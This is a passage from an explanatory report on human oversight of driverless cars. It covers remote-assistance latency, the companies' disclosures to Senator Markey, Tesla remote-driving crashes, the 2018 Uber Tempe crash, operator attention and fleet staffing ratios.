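The ADS can also treat an answer as temporary. A "No" about a school bus may be correct when the assistant gives it but wrong a second later if the driver turns on the red lights. Instructions from people on the street have a similar problem. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo announced a recall in November 2026 after a collision in which one of its cars obeyed a police officer's directions and something then temporarily hid the officer. After receiving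 a "No" about a school bus, a car could keep watching the stop arms as it approaches and stop again if they still appear to be out.

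## Delay and loss of connection

A remote assistant's answer can be out of date even if the assistant replies at once, because the picture on the workstation is already slightly old and the answer takes time to reach the car. Latency is the time information takes to travel between car and workstation, one way unless stated otherwise. Waymo compares its latency to the blink of an eye, which is accurate for a single trip, but a help request requires a trip in each direction plus time for the assistant to think.

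### Where the time goes

In *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026), Provost, Hawlader and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg measured the full delay in remote driving. They attached motion sensors to the steering wheels of a research car and a remote station. When the car's wheel moved, a small lamp lit up in front of the car's camera, and a light sensor on the remote screen recorded when the lamp appeared there. With the car parked and connected over a commercial 5G network, the whole loop took about half a second.

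| Stage | Average time |
|---|---|
| Camera captures the image and passes it on | 120 ms |
| Car's computer processes and compresses the image | 39 ms |
| Network carries the image | 15 ms |
| Workstation decodes the image | 11 ms |
| Screen displays the image | 8 ms |
| Workstation reads the steering wheel and prepares a command | 15 ms |
| Network carries the command | 10 ms |
| Car's computer processes the command | 10 ms |
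| Steering system turns the car's wheel | 270 ms |

Provost and colleagues estimated the two largest figures by subtracting the other stages from the totals. The network accounted for about 5% of the delay, and switching from 5G to 4G added less than 20 milliseconds to the median. A faster camera and steering system would have reduced this car's delay more than a faster network. The steering stage applies only to remote driving, since remote assistants answer questions but do not steer.

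The network's share of the delay depends on the size of the image. The average compressed image was about 21 kilobits and took 15 milliseconds to send. At the same data rate, the largest images, at 50 kilobits, would have taken about 36 milliseconds. On a weak connection, the software must therefore send either a sharp image that arrives late or a blurry one that arrives sooner.

*Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (Cauchi, Solida and colleagues, 2026) reports a delay of 150 to 160 milliseconds from camera to screen in a laboratory, not counting the delay a wireless network would add. The researchers also sent video over 5G from a car driving around Modena, Italy, at about 30 km/h. The network usually delivered nearly all the data, but delivery often fell to about 90% in dense streets and at complex intersections. A car may well need help in such places, and missing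 data can freeze or break up the picture.

Cauchi and colleagues conclude that a total delay of 162 to 178 milliseconds is good enough for remote driving. But they also write that remote driving systems typically aim for 100 to 150 milliseconds, and their total leaves out the time to send a command back and carry it out.

### How old the scene is when the answer arrives

A vehicle travels a distance equal to its speed multiplied by the delay before information about it reaches the overseer. At 25 mph (11.2 meters per second), a car covers about 2.8 meters in 250 milliseconds and 5.6 meters in 500 milliseconds.

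The assistant usually takes much longer to respond than the signal takes to travel in either direction. Suppose an assistant overseas gets a picture after 250 milliseconds, thinks for five seconds and sends an answer that takes another 250 milliseconds to arrive. By the time the answer arrives, the first picture is 5.5 seconds old. In that time, another car traveling at 25 mph has moved about 61 meters, and a pedestrian has walked nearly 8 meters, enough to cross two lanes. The car that sent the request has probably moved very little, because requests at Motional typically come from cars that are stationary or moving very slowly, according to the company's letter to Markey.

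With a delay of 150 milliseconds each way, the total would fall from 5.5 seconds to 5.3. A slower assistant makes a much bigger difference. The beginners in the Karlsruhe experiment took 28 seconds to classify an obstacle, long enough for a car at 25 mph to travel more than 300 meters. Waiting for a free assistant can add to the delay.

Live video reduces the problem, because an assistant who keeps watching can notice changes until they answer. The time since the assistant last looked at the relevant part of the street matters most. An assistant who checks the oncoming lane and then spends ten seconds drawing a path is relying on a view at least ten seconds old.

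Delay could explain the wrong answer in Austin, as Markey's office suggested, but an ordinary delay would not have been enough. The bus already had its stop arms out when the car sent its question about them. A picture showing them folded in would have to be from before then, so it would probably have been seconds old, or frozen. A blurry picture seems a more likely cause than a slight delay.

### What the companies report

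Senator Edward J. Markey asked the companies for their average and worst-case latency. The table combines figures from their letters with figures they later gave his office. The last column shows how far a car travels at 25 mph during each delay.

| Company | Latency | Kind of figure | Distance at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centers | 150 ms | Median | 1.7 m |
| Waymo, centers abroad | 250 ms | Median | 2.8 m |
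| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | Usual range | 1.1–1.6 m |
| May Mobility | 500 ms | Worst case | 5.6 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Average | 2.2 m |
| Motional, car to assistant | 300 ms | Average | 3.4 m |
| Motional, assistant to car | 80 ms | Average | 0.9 m |
| Zoox | 333 ms | Worst case | 3.7 m |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not given | – | – |

These figures are hard to compare. Waymo's figure is a median, so half of its messages take longer, by an amount the median doesn't show. May Mobility and Zoox look worse partly because they disclosed a worst case. The companies may also have measured different things. May Mobility's usual range is below the 150 to 160 milliseconds that Cauchi and colleagues measured between camera and screen without a wireless network, so that range may cover only transmission.

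In Motional's figures, information takes almost four times as long to travel from the car to the assistant as it does to come back. This is probably because the car sends video, which contains far more data than the assistant's short answer and has to be compressed first.

Waymo and Markey's office disagree about how much distance affects latency. Waymo says its two US centers have the same latency although they are more than 1,000 miles apart, because the route through the network matters more than physical distance. The office replies that latency is two-thirds higher for Waymo's staff overseas. Both are right, but the extra 100 milliseconds each way is a weak argument against using overseas staff for advice, though it would be a stronger argument against having them drive the cars.

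### Experiments on delay and poor video

Engineers often quote delay limits for remote driving, but the evidence behind them is mixed. Provost and colleagues cite a 2002 paper by Pantel and Wolf about multiplayer computer games for the view that performance begins to suffer at 100 milliseconds and becomes unacceptable above 500. They also cite a 2007 paper on remotely operated robots that recommends a maximum of 170 milliseconds. Markey's office cites 2019 research by Neumeier and colleagues to suggest that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

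An earlier test from the Luxembourg laboratory used a modified Kia Soul on a 5G network. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025) found that video took 202 milliseconds on average to get from camera to screen, and sometimes more than 300. A command and its acknowledgment together took only 47 milliseconds, but the car could take up to 750 milliseconds to carry out a steering command. Testouri and colleagues judged the system safe below 20 km/h (about 12 mph) based on these delays, but did not count driving errors at different speeds.

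A changing delay is harder to handle than a steady one, according to earlier research cited by Cauchi and colleagues. A driver can learn to turn the wheel a little early if the delay is always the same. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) reports that the performance of camera-based lane keeping does not worsen in proportion to the delay. A system that works well with a short delay might therefore do much worse with a somewhat longer one.

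*Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) describes a method that compensates for delay in remote driving by predicting the vehicle's path. Nine people practiced driving with a long delay in a simulation before the test. A run was valid only if the average speed was at least 18 km/h, so drivers could not cope with the delay just by driving very slowly.

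*Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) classifies 183 occasions on Las Vegas streets when a safety driver in the car had to intervene because of the remote driver's performance. Delay may have contributed to some of these interventions, but poor judgment or lack of practice may have as well, and the study emphasizes targeted training.

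Researchers know much less about delay in remote assistance. Markey's office says no research or federal standard has identified a latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous. The German experiments with remote assistants varied the weather and the video resolution, but not the video delay. Researchers could test the effect of delay by varying it and counting how often assistants approve an unsafe path.

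### Tesla's remote driving

Delay matters more when a person controls the car directly. Suppose a remote driver sees the car drifting toward a curb and turns the wheel. The picture shows no change for half a second, so the driver turns the wheel further. Both corrections then take effect, and the car swings too far the other way. An assistant who tells a car to pass an obstacle on the left does not have this problem, because the ADS steers using current data from its sensors.

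Tesla limits the risk mainly by capping remote driving at 10 mph. According to its letter to Markey, a takeover can start only at 2 mph or less, and the system limits acceleration and checks the connection and the car's condition before accepting commands. During a half-second delay like the one in Luxembourg, a car moves about 2.2 meters at 10 mph but less than half a meter at 2 mph. Latency therefore matters more for Tesla than for the other companies, but Tesla gave no figure for it.

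By October 2026, Tesla had reported five crashes while a person was driving one of its robotaxis remotely. The table draws on *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* (Lambert, 2026) and *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (Electrek, 2026).

| Date and place | Situation | Crash |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The ADS would not go forward | Drove up a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph |
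| January 2026, Austin | Safety monitor in the car asked for navigation help | Hit a construction barricade at 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | Car needed help leaving a dead-end road | Hit a hidden tree stump on a grassy slope at 2 mph |
| August 2026, Dallas | Car was stuck between a concrete mixer truck and a parked SUV | Touched the SUV at 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | Car was in an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster | Hit the dumpster at about 1 mph |

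Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, still counted five crashes under remote driving in late November, out of 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes. The blog found none in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, which is unsurprising because both companies say their staff do not drive the cars.

Lambert points out that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. But crash reports would not include a takeover that went well, and Tesla does not disclose the total number of takeovers, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate.

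The crash descriptions that Lambert and Electrek quote do not mention delay, but it could have contributed to the two faster crashes, since a car at 8 or 9 mph travels about 2 meters in half a second. The car in Dallas would have moved only 9 centimeters in that time, so difficulty judging a narrow gap on a screen is a more likely cause. In Houston, the tree stump was hidden. A lower speed limit would make such crashes less severe, but a remote driver would also need a better view of the space close to the car.

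### Old pictures and lost connections

None of the seven companies told Markey what an assistant's screen shows when the picture is out of date. A frozen image of an empty street looks just like live video of one. A screen could distinguish them by showing the picture's age, or by covering the picture with a warning once it is more than, say, half a second old. A short recording can also mislead because it ends while events continue, as happened with the clip that Cruise's staff saw after the October 2023 crash.

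Different parts of a screen can also be out of date by different amounts. In the system that Testouri and colleagues tested, the car's speed and steering position were sent separately from the video. A speed reading would take about 23 milliseconds to arrive, half of the 47-millisecond round trip, so it could be nearly 180 milliseconds newer than the picture next to it. The gap is small, but if the video froze while the speed reading kept changing, the operator might assume the whole screen was live.

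Companies disclose more about answers that arrive late. May Mobility says its system prevents a car from carrying out expired commands, and Waymo tells its staff to escalate the problem if latency becomes significant. An expiry time stops the car from acting on an answer that spent too long on the network, but an answer that arrives quickly can still be based on an outdated image. To detect this, the software would have to send the image's timestamp with the answer so that the car could check whether the scene had changed.

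If the connection fails completely, most of the companies say the car looks after itself:

- Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find an appropriate place to pull over. If one of its centers has an outage, its system reassigns the work to another.
- Motional's cars move to a safe position, or stay in one, and come to a controlled stop.
- Nuro's system has backup connections, and its cars automatically come to a "safe state" if all of them fail.
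- Zoox's robotaxis can operate without a connection to remote staff and can pull over on their own.

Markey's office objects that these plans assume the car can reach a safe place without help. This objection is weak for a car that is driving normally when it loses the connection, but much stronger for one that has already stopped and asked for help because it cannot find a way forward. If that car is at a complex intersection, where Cauchi and colleagues often found weaker 5G coverage, it may have to wait there until the connection returns or field staff arrive.

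A lost connection is most urgent during remote driving, because the person steering can no longer see the street or stop the car. Tesla says it checks the connection before accepting commands, but it does not explain in its letter what the car does if the connection fails partway through a maneuver. The car would need to brake as soon as commands stopped arriving, since at 10 mph it travels about 4.5 meters per second.

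## Keeping human attention and awareness

A sharp picture and a fast connection are of little use if the overseer isn't paying attention or doesn't understand the scene. Attention is the problem for safety drivers, who tend to watch less and less closely over hours in a reliable car. Remote assistants don't have to watch an uneventful road for long, but they can struggle to understand a scene because they join it partway through and have only seconds to make sense of it.

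### Watching a machine that rarely fails

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the best-known account of the first problem, predates driverless cars. It looked mainly at industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a person stood by in case something went wrong. Designers automated these plants partly because they considered people unreliable, but they left people the jobs they did not know how to automate, such as noticing that the computer had failed and taking over from it.

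People are bad at noticing rare failures. Bainbridge cites experiments Mackworth published in 1950 as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An automatic alarm with a sound therefore has to detect the failures, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm itself stops working. Managers sometimes made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

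Taking over is difficult because skills fade without practice. An experienced plant operator could bring a process smoothly to a new setting, while a beginner overshot and had to correct. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Takeovers also tend to come when something unusual has happened, so they require more skill than normal operation.

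Tesla's remote drivers fit this description better than safety drivers, who probably get some practice driving their own cars home. A Tesla remote driver takes control only after everything else has failed, so they get few chances to practice, and those come in awkward situations. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, regular practice on a simulator. Bainbridge also thought that the most successful automation might need the most spending on training, because its operators would get so little experience at work.

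Mica Endsley, an engineer, studied what happens to people's understanding when they are "out of the loop", meaning they only watch while a machine makes the decisions. *Analyzing Factors Influencing Situation Awareness in Autonomous Vehicles* credits Endsley with the three levels of situation awareness. In an experiment published in 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task with varying amounts of help from a computer, which then failed. People with lower awareness under automation took longer to decide what to do after it failed. The researchers thought the main reason was that people had been receiving information passively instead of working with it. On this view, a safety driver can watch the road the whole time without working out what to do next, and so still be slow to respond.

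### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The main account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Uber required the safety driver to watch the road and the ADS, keep both hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, and take control in an emergency. The driver also had to report unusual events on a tablet in the middle of the dashboard, using one or two taps to tag something outside (such as a stopped school bus), an odd action by the ADS, or an equipment problem. While the car was moving, the tablet showed the route and the car's progress. The NTSB does not describe any display of detected objects, so the tablet probably did not show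 that the ADS was having trouble identifying Herzberg.

Until the fall of 2017, a second person sat in the passenger seat and did the tagging on a laptop. After introducing the tablet, Uber gave both jobs to the safety driver, which allowed it to run more test cars. Cruise still used two people, according to Fortune (2019). The tablet made tagging easier, but the NTSB found that the change gave the driver more to do, including tasks that required looking away from the road. It also removed someone who might have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road.

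A camera inside the car recorded where the driver was looking, and the ADS recorded what it had detected.

| Seconds before impact | ADS | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down toward the center console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
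| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, but holds back braking for one second without an alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control as the driver steers | Begins to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The driver's phone was streaming a television show, although Uber banned phone use. The car had been moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and the driver spent 34% of that time looking down toward the bottom of the console. The longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on an earlier pass along the same street. At the 45 mph speed limit, a car covers a third of a mile in that time. The driver told investigators that the tablet had been the distraction, but it recorded no taps in the 19 minutes before the crash.

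The NTSB calls this a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system poorly because it seldom fails. The driver had completed the route 73 times with the ADS driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Dozens of uneventful trips seem to have made watching a show feel safe. The half-hour limit on vigilance explains this case less well, because the show began streaming 42 minutes before the crash, before the car had reached a public road, so the driver was not attentive at first and then distracted later.

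Uber could have detected phone use with the cameras in its cars, but it seldom reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone rule, retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked video of this driver before the crash.

An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, which the NTSB thought was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It is less clear that a warning from the ADS would have saved her. Earlier in the trip, when the ADS sounded an alert because it was disengaging, the driver took control three seconds later. Judging by that response, an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have come too late.

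The Volvo's own safety system might have done better, but Uber had set it to turn off whenever the ADS was driving, partly because the two radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash, varying Herzberg's walking speed and direction and assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. It avoided the crash in 17 versions and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

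### Joining a scene partway through

*Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers and standards writers developed their ideas about awareness for drivers inside the car and need to revise them for remote operators.

An assistant can answer some requests with little background. Mutzenich and colleagues give the example of a large model dog traveling along a highway. Software may classify it as an animal and then find that it is moving far too fast for one, but a person can see what it is almost at once. Other requests depend on what happened in the previous minute. A row of stationary cars could be a traffic jam or a line of parked vehicles, and an assistant who saw them arrive would know which.

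In the plants Bainbridge described, operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. This let them form expectations about what the plant would do next and what they might have to do about it. Bainbridge wrote that a person who has to act at once can use only a minimum of information. Waymo's assistants answer in seconds, so they have to work with that minimum on every request.

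A second paper, *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021), examines what people take in from driving videos. Ten people watched eight videos filmed on motorways, rural roads, residential streets and other main roads. When each video stopped, they described aloud what was happening and what could happen next. The researchers chose open descriptions because fixed questions limit what people report, as the narrow question in Austin did.

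The participants had an easier task than a remote assistant has. They had seen what happened before the video stopped, and they did not have to make a decision that a car would act on. A test closer to the real job would start with a car that had already stopped and measure how long people took before they could describe the scene correctly.

Video also leaves out the physical sensations that help people in a car judge its speed and the slope of the road. Linkov and Vanžura (2021), in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, recommend asking remote drivers about both. They advise against interrupting remote drivers with questions on public roads, where they consider eye tracking and observer ratings more suitable. Eye tracking would suit remote assistants too, because their screens stay in one place. It could show whether an assistant looked at the far lane before approving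 a path across it.

A workstation can show overseers some of what they missed. Waymo's assistants can rewind the video, but this takes time, and the live scene changes while they do it. An automatic replay of the ten seconds before the car stopped, shown at double speed beside the live picture, would take five seconds. A line of text giving the reason for the stop would be quicker still, provided the car had identified the reason correctly.

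### An alert that made people more patient

Overseers can also intervene too readily. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) tested this with 24 people acting as remote monitors. Each person watched three to nine simulated cars in four 15-minute trials, and had to identify stuck cars and pass them to an imaginary colleague.

Each car's video had a stopwatch showing how long the car had been stationary, a text message explaining the stop, such as "Stopped At Traffic Lights", and a colored border. Green meant that the car was moving. Amber appeared after ten seconds at a standstill and meant that the car predicted the stop would be temporary, while red meant that it might be unable to continue.

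The average stop lasted about 20 seconds. About once every ten minutes, each car made a longer stop, averaging 51 seconds, that Bogg and Birrell had designed to prompt participants to intervene. In these longer stops, the car requested help, stayed still after a light turned green, or stopped without giving a reason.

Bogg and Birrell tested the amber alert by withholding it from the last stop of one car in every trial. Half of these stops were meant to prompt an intervention, and half were harmless stops of similar length. Participants intervened more often without the alert, both at the stops meant to prompt them (p = 0.004) and at the harmless ones (p = 0.002). The researchers had expected them to miss more problems.

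Bogg and Birrell suggest that an unexplained stop creates a tension that people want to resolve, and that doing something feels more responsible than waiting. The alert eased this tension by suggesting that the car was aware of its situation. Other results fit this explanation. The longer a car stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene, with a correlation of 0.83. Stops for passengers to get in or out accounted for 54% of all unnecessary interventions. These stops lasted 45 seconds on average, and participants could not see the passengers' progress.

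The text messages mattered more than the color. Participants intervened 92% of the time when a car requested help and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not.

The main result may have another explanation. When the researchers withheld the alert, the border did not change color, so it presumably stayed green. Participants would have seen a border that meant "moving" around a car that had been standing still for half a minute, while a stopwatch showed how long it had been stopped. They could reasonably have suspected a fault. The experiment therefore tested what happens when an expected alert fails to appear, and the results may differ for a screen designed without one. The stops without an alert also always came last for that car, when participants had the most practice and may have been tired.

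The alert also reduced interventions in stops that might have needed one, and Bogg and Birrell call the alert a "double-edged sword". An unnecessary intervention wastes a colleague's time, but failing to intervene when needed could leave a car blocking a junction.

The study's advice is to show a reassuring message when the car is working as expected and no message when it is unsure. Showing no message seems risky, because a blank space could also mean that the software has crashed or the connection has dropped, and the overseer has to notice that a message is missing. Since participants nearly always acted on the messages, a plain statement that the car cannot tell why it stopped would probably work better.

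### Trust, false alarms and control

The amber border shows how a display can cause over-trust. It signaled to participants that the car was expected to move again soon, but this was only the software's estimate. If the estimate was wrong, the color gave people a reason to keep waiting. A label such as "estimate: temporary stop", with the usual length of such stops next to the stopwatch, would let an overseer see when the estimate had become doubtful.

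Overseers who trust the car too little waste effort. One participant in the same experiment said that a passenger stop began to look like a malfunction as it went on without any news. An update such as "passenger still boarding" could have prevented an unnecessary call. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. A remote assistant who redraws every path the car proposes would have the same problem.

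False alarms can produce under-trust even when each alarm is a sensible precaution. Suppose, for illustration, that a test car meets one real emergency every 10,000 miles and wrongly detects one every 100 miles. The safety driver would get about 100 false alarms for each real one, and most people would stop reacting long before the real one came. Uber was worried about false alarms when it programmed its ADS to delay braking for a second, though it was mainly concerned that the car would make violent maneuvers for no reason.

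The car could respond to a doubtful object by highlighting it on the display, playing a soft tone and easing off the accelerator, and save the loud alarm for a confirmed hazard. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, which gives the car more time to check what it has detected, so the result may not apply at 45 mph.

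The same second in Tempe shows how people and software can each leave a task to the other. The ADS had predicted a collision and was waiting, in part, for the safety driver to act, while the driver was relying on the ADS. Neither was braking, and the car gave no light or sound to alert the driver that it was waiting.

Remote driving carries a similar risk whenever control passes between the driver and the software. If a Tesla remote driver releases the controls believing that the ADS has resumed, but the software is still waiting for a command, the car might stop in traffic or roll on for a moment. A large label reading "You are driving", with a sound whenever it changed, would make this mistake less likely. Requiring the driver to confirm each change of control would be safer still.

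### Shifts, breaks and phones

Senator Markey asked the seven companies how long their remote staff work and how they manage fatigue and distraction. Motional and Nuro gave no working hours, although Nuro says it has a fatigue program. The table shows what the others disclosed.

| Company | Shift | Breaks | Measures against fatigue and distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night, three or four days a week | Lunch and other breaks, away from the workstation | Time off for fatigue; limits on phones and irrelevant conversation |
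| May Mobility | 8 hours 15 minutes, including lunch | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 for lunch | Questions about rest before each shift; phones out of reach; no web browsing |
| Tesla | 7.5 hours of active work, for at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 for lunch | Software that detects inattention |
| Waymo | Typically 9 hours, including nights | Staff can log out when tired | No personal devices on the operations floor |
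| Zoox | Not given | "Regular" breaks and lunch | Supervisors monitor performance in real time |

Aurora has the longest shifts, at 12 hours. Interiano says these let the company support its trucks around the clock, and they give staff three or four days off each week. But mistakes are a clear risk in the last hours of a night shift that long, and Aurora does not say how often staff get breaks. May Mobility's schedule is the most specific and, as described, the most cautious. Its staff work only during the day, which is easier to arrange for a small service.

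After the Tempe crash, Uber cut the time its safety drivers could drive before a compulsory break from four and a half hours to two, with at most four hours in the driver's seat per shift. Even May Mobility's 75 minutes is well beyond the half hour that Bainbridge gives as the limit for watching a quiet display. That limit may not apply to remote assistants who receive a steady flow of requests, but the companies do not say how many requests an assistant handles in an hour. The rate matters because an assistant could be overworked at one request every two minutes and drowsy at one every 40 minutes.

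Breaks that depend on staff reporting their own tiredness have a weakness, because people have reasons not to report it. Waymo's system makes reporting easy, since logging out removes the person from the pool and sends the work to others. Tesla says in its letter to Markey that staff who report fatigue do not have to continue, but also that fatigued driving leads to immediate removal and possibly dismissal, so a tired employee might reasonably keep quiet.

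Phone bans are useful only if somebody enforces them. Uber banned phones, put a camera in every car and made violations punishable by dismissal, but its safety driver still watched television at work. Remote staff are easier to supervise because they sit in one room. May Mobility's managers observe staff during their shifts, and Tesla's software is supposed to detect inattention, though the company does not explain how.

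Some kinds of supervision may make judgment worse. Waymo measures its assistants' accuracy and speed, and immediately after a mistake it withdraws their certification until they have retrained. This should discourage carelessness, but it could also discourage assistants from rewinding the video or questioning an odd request. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for their intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further, criticizing specialists for treating variation in how people work as a fault to control, when few of their own solutions would work without it. An assistant who departs from the usual procedure because a scene looks wrong may be making a mistake, or may be using the judgment the company needs a human for.

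None of the letters reports whether assistants make more mistakes late in a shift. Companies that keep logs could compare error rates in the first and last hours, or just before and after a break.

### Whether waiting for requests solves the problem

Remote assistants respond to requests, so they avoid the problem that Mackworth studied. They don't have to stare at an empty road for hours in case something happens, and each request is a clear signal to pay attention. They also get plenty of practice at common tasks, but they have to rely on training for rare ones, such as using Waymo's tool for creeping off a fast road.

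Answering requests can also become routine. An assistant who has approved 40 good paths in a row may look less carefully at the next one, much as plant operators wrote down numbers without taking them in. Waymo's cars resolve most of their own questions before an answer arrives, so assistants could come to think their answers seldom matter. Bainbridge wrote that people develop practical knowledge only by using it and finding out whether it worked, but a Waymo assistant returns to the pool once the car proceeds and may not learn how the answer turned out. Monthly coaching based on a sample of past requests provides some feedback. Adding recorded scenes with known hazards to the queue would provide more and also measure attention, as long as the software kept these tests separate from real cars' requests.

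The larger difficulty is that the car now has to detect when it needs help. The ADS in Tempe repeatedly reclassified Herzberg for four seconds without treating the changes as a sign of trouble, and it did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. A request for help at that point would have come too late, even for rested, attentive assistants.

Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm fails therefore also applies to a car's requests for help. Fleet monitors may catch a car that has stopped for too long, and passengers may report one that is driving strangely, but both can easily miss a brief mistake by a moving car. Outsiders may notice instead, as Austin's school district did when Waymo cars passed its buses.

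A separate program could do some of this monitoring without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. It could alert staff when a car brakes hard, keeps relabeling a nearby object, or drives at a speed that does not fit the surrounding traffic. The program would need to be independent enough of the ADS not to repeat its mistakes. The Volvo's own braking system had that independence before Uber turned it off. The program would also produce false alarms, and staff would need enough time and a good enough view of the street to recognize them.

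## How many cars one person can oversee

According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any given time in February 2026 and a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars. The assistants only answer requests, so this ratio is less alarming than it would be if they had to watch the cars. Whether 70 people are enough depends on how often cars request help, how long each answer takes and whether many requests arrive at once.

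### The fleet dashboard

An assistant's workstation shows the car that needs help. The person monitoring the fleet also needs to see unanswered requests. According to Wolf and colleagues, this person ranks the requests and forwards those about driving to an assistant. They cite Dix and colleagues, who argue that one person cannot oversee a fleet and help a single car at the same time, because each task requires so much effort to understand what is going on. Wolf and colleagues think one person could do both in a fleet of only a few vehicles.

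Companies have published only fragments of their fleet dashboards, so this table describes a generic one.

| Part of the dashboard | What it shows | What staff can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Where the cars are; closed streets and power cuts | Keep cars out of an area |
| Vehicle states | Driving, waiting for an answer, stopped, charging or faulty | Notice a car that has stopped without asking for help |
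| Request queue | Each unanswered request and how long it has waited | See a backlog forming |
| Priorities | Which cars are blocking traffic or an emergency vehicle | Help those cars first |
| Staff load | How many assistants are free at each center | Call in more people or take cars off the road |

Priorities matter because if Waymo's assistants answered requests strictly in the order they arrived, they could help a car waiting for a cleanliness check before one blocking an ambulance.

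Zoox tracks its assistants' workload in real time. When they are too busy, it can bring in more assistants, transfer work to another center or make fewer robotaxis available. Reducing the number of available cars is probably the most dependable of these measures in a citywide emergency, because extra staff may not arrive in time.

A dashboard that shows only average waiting times could hide long delays. Suppose 3,000 cars each send one request, and 2,900 get an answer in 10 seconds while the other 100 wait 10 minutes. The average wait is about 30 seconds, even if all 100 cars are blocking intersections in the same neighborhood. Showing the longest wait on a map would be more informative.

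### Fan-out

Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can handle with a measure called fan-out, which *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits to Olsen and Goodrich:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with the robot when it needs attention. If a car can drive for 20 minutes between requests and each request takes 20 seconds, the fan-out, or number of cars one person can oversee, is (1,200 + 20) ÷ 20 = 61.

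This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the cars request help one at a time and that the assistant never pauses. The 20 seconds also have to include the time the assistant needs to understand an unfamiliar street.

People have handled far fewer robots in experiments. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) summarizes tests by Olsen and Wood in which people gave search goals to simulated robots. The benefit of adding robots tapered off at about eight, though Olsen and Wood thought this number depended heavily on the task. The same paper cites experiments by Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman in which interface design greatly affected how many robots people could control.

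Better automation increases fan-out by letting people leave a robot alone for longer. In *Plan or not* (2014), participants worked with a search-and-rescue robot while answering puzzle questions. Fan-out was 2.30 when the robot could plan for itself and 1.66 when it could not. By the formula, participants spent about 43% of their time on the robot when it could plan and 60% when it could not. Their puzzle accuracy also differed significantly between the two conditions.

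Sharing a person's attention among several robots can make them perform worse. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), a person guided simulated robots through cluttered scenes, either one at a time or four at once. With a limit of five minutes per scene, guiding four at once cut the person's maximum time for 20 scenes from 100 minutes to 25. But planning took slightly longer, the robots succeeded less often, and the system spent an average of 15 seconds waiting for the person.

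These robots needed guidance much more often than a robotaxi should, so their low fan-out does not show that 43 cars are too many. The increase in workload is more relevant, and it also appeared in the ROADS study, where one person guided up to four simulated cars through road works. An assistant handling several cars at once may well make more mistakes, even if the average number of requests looks manageable.

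### Requests as a queue

Fan-out does not describe what happens when two cars ask at the same moment. For that, researchers use the mathematics of queues, which call centers use to decide how many people to employ. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies a standard call center formula, Erlang C, to remote operators. It needs three quantities:

- the arrival rate, λ, which is the number of requests per hour
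- the handling rate, μ, which is the number of requests one person can answer per hour
- the number of staff, N

Dividing λ by μ gives A, the average number of people the requests keep busy. If N is greater than A, the probability that a request has to wait is

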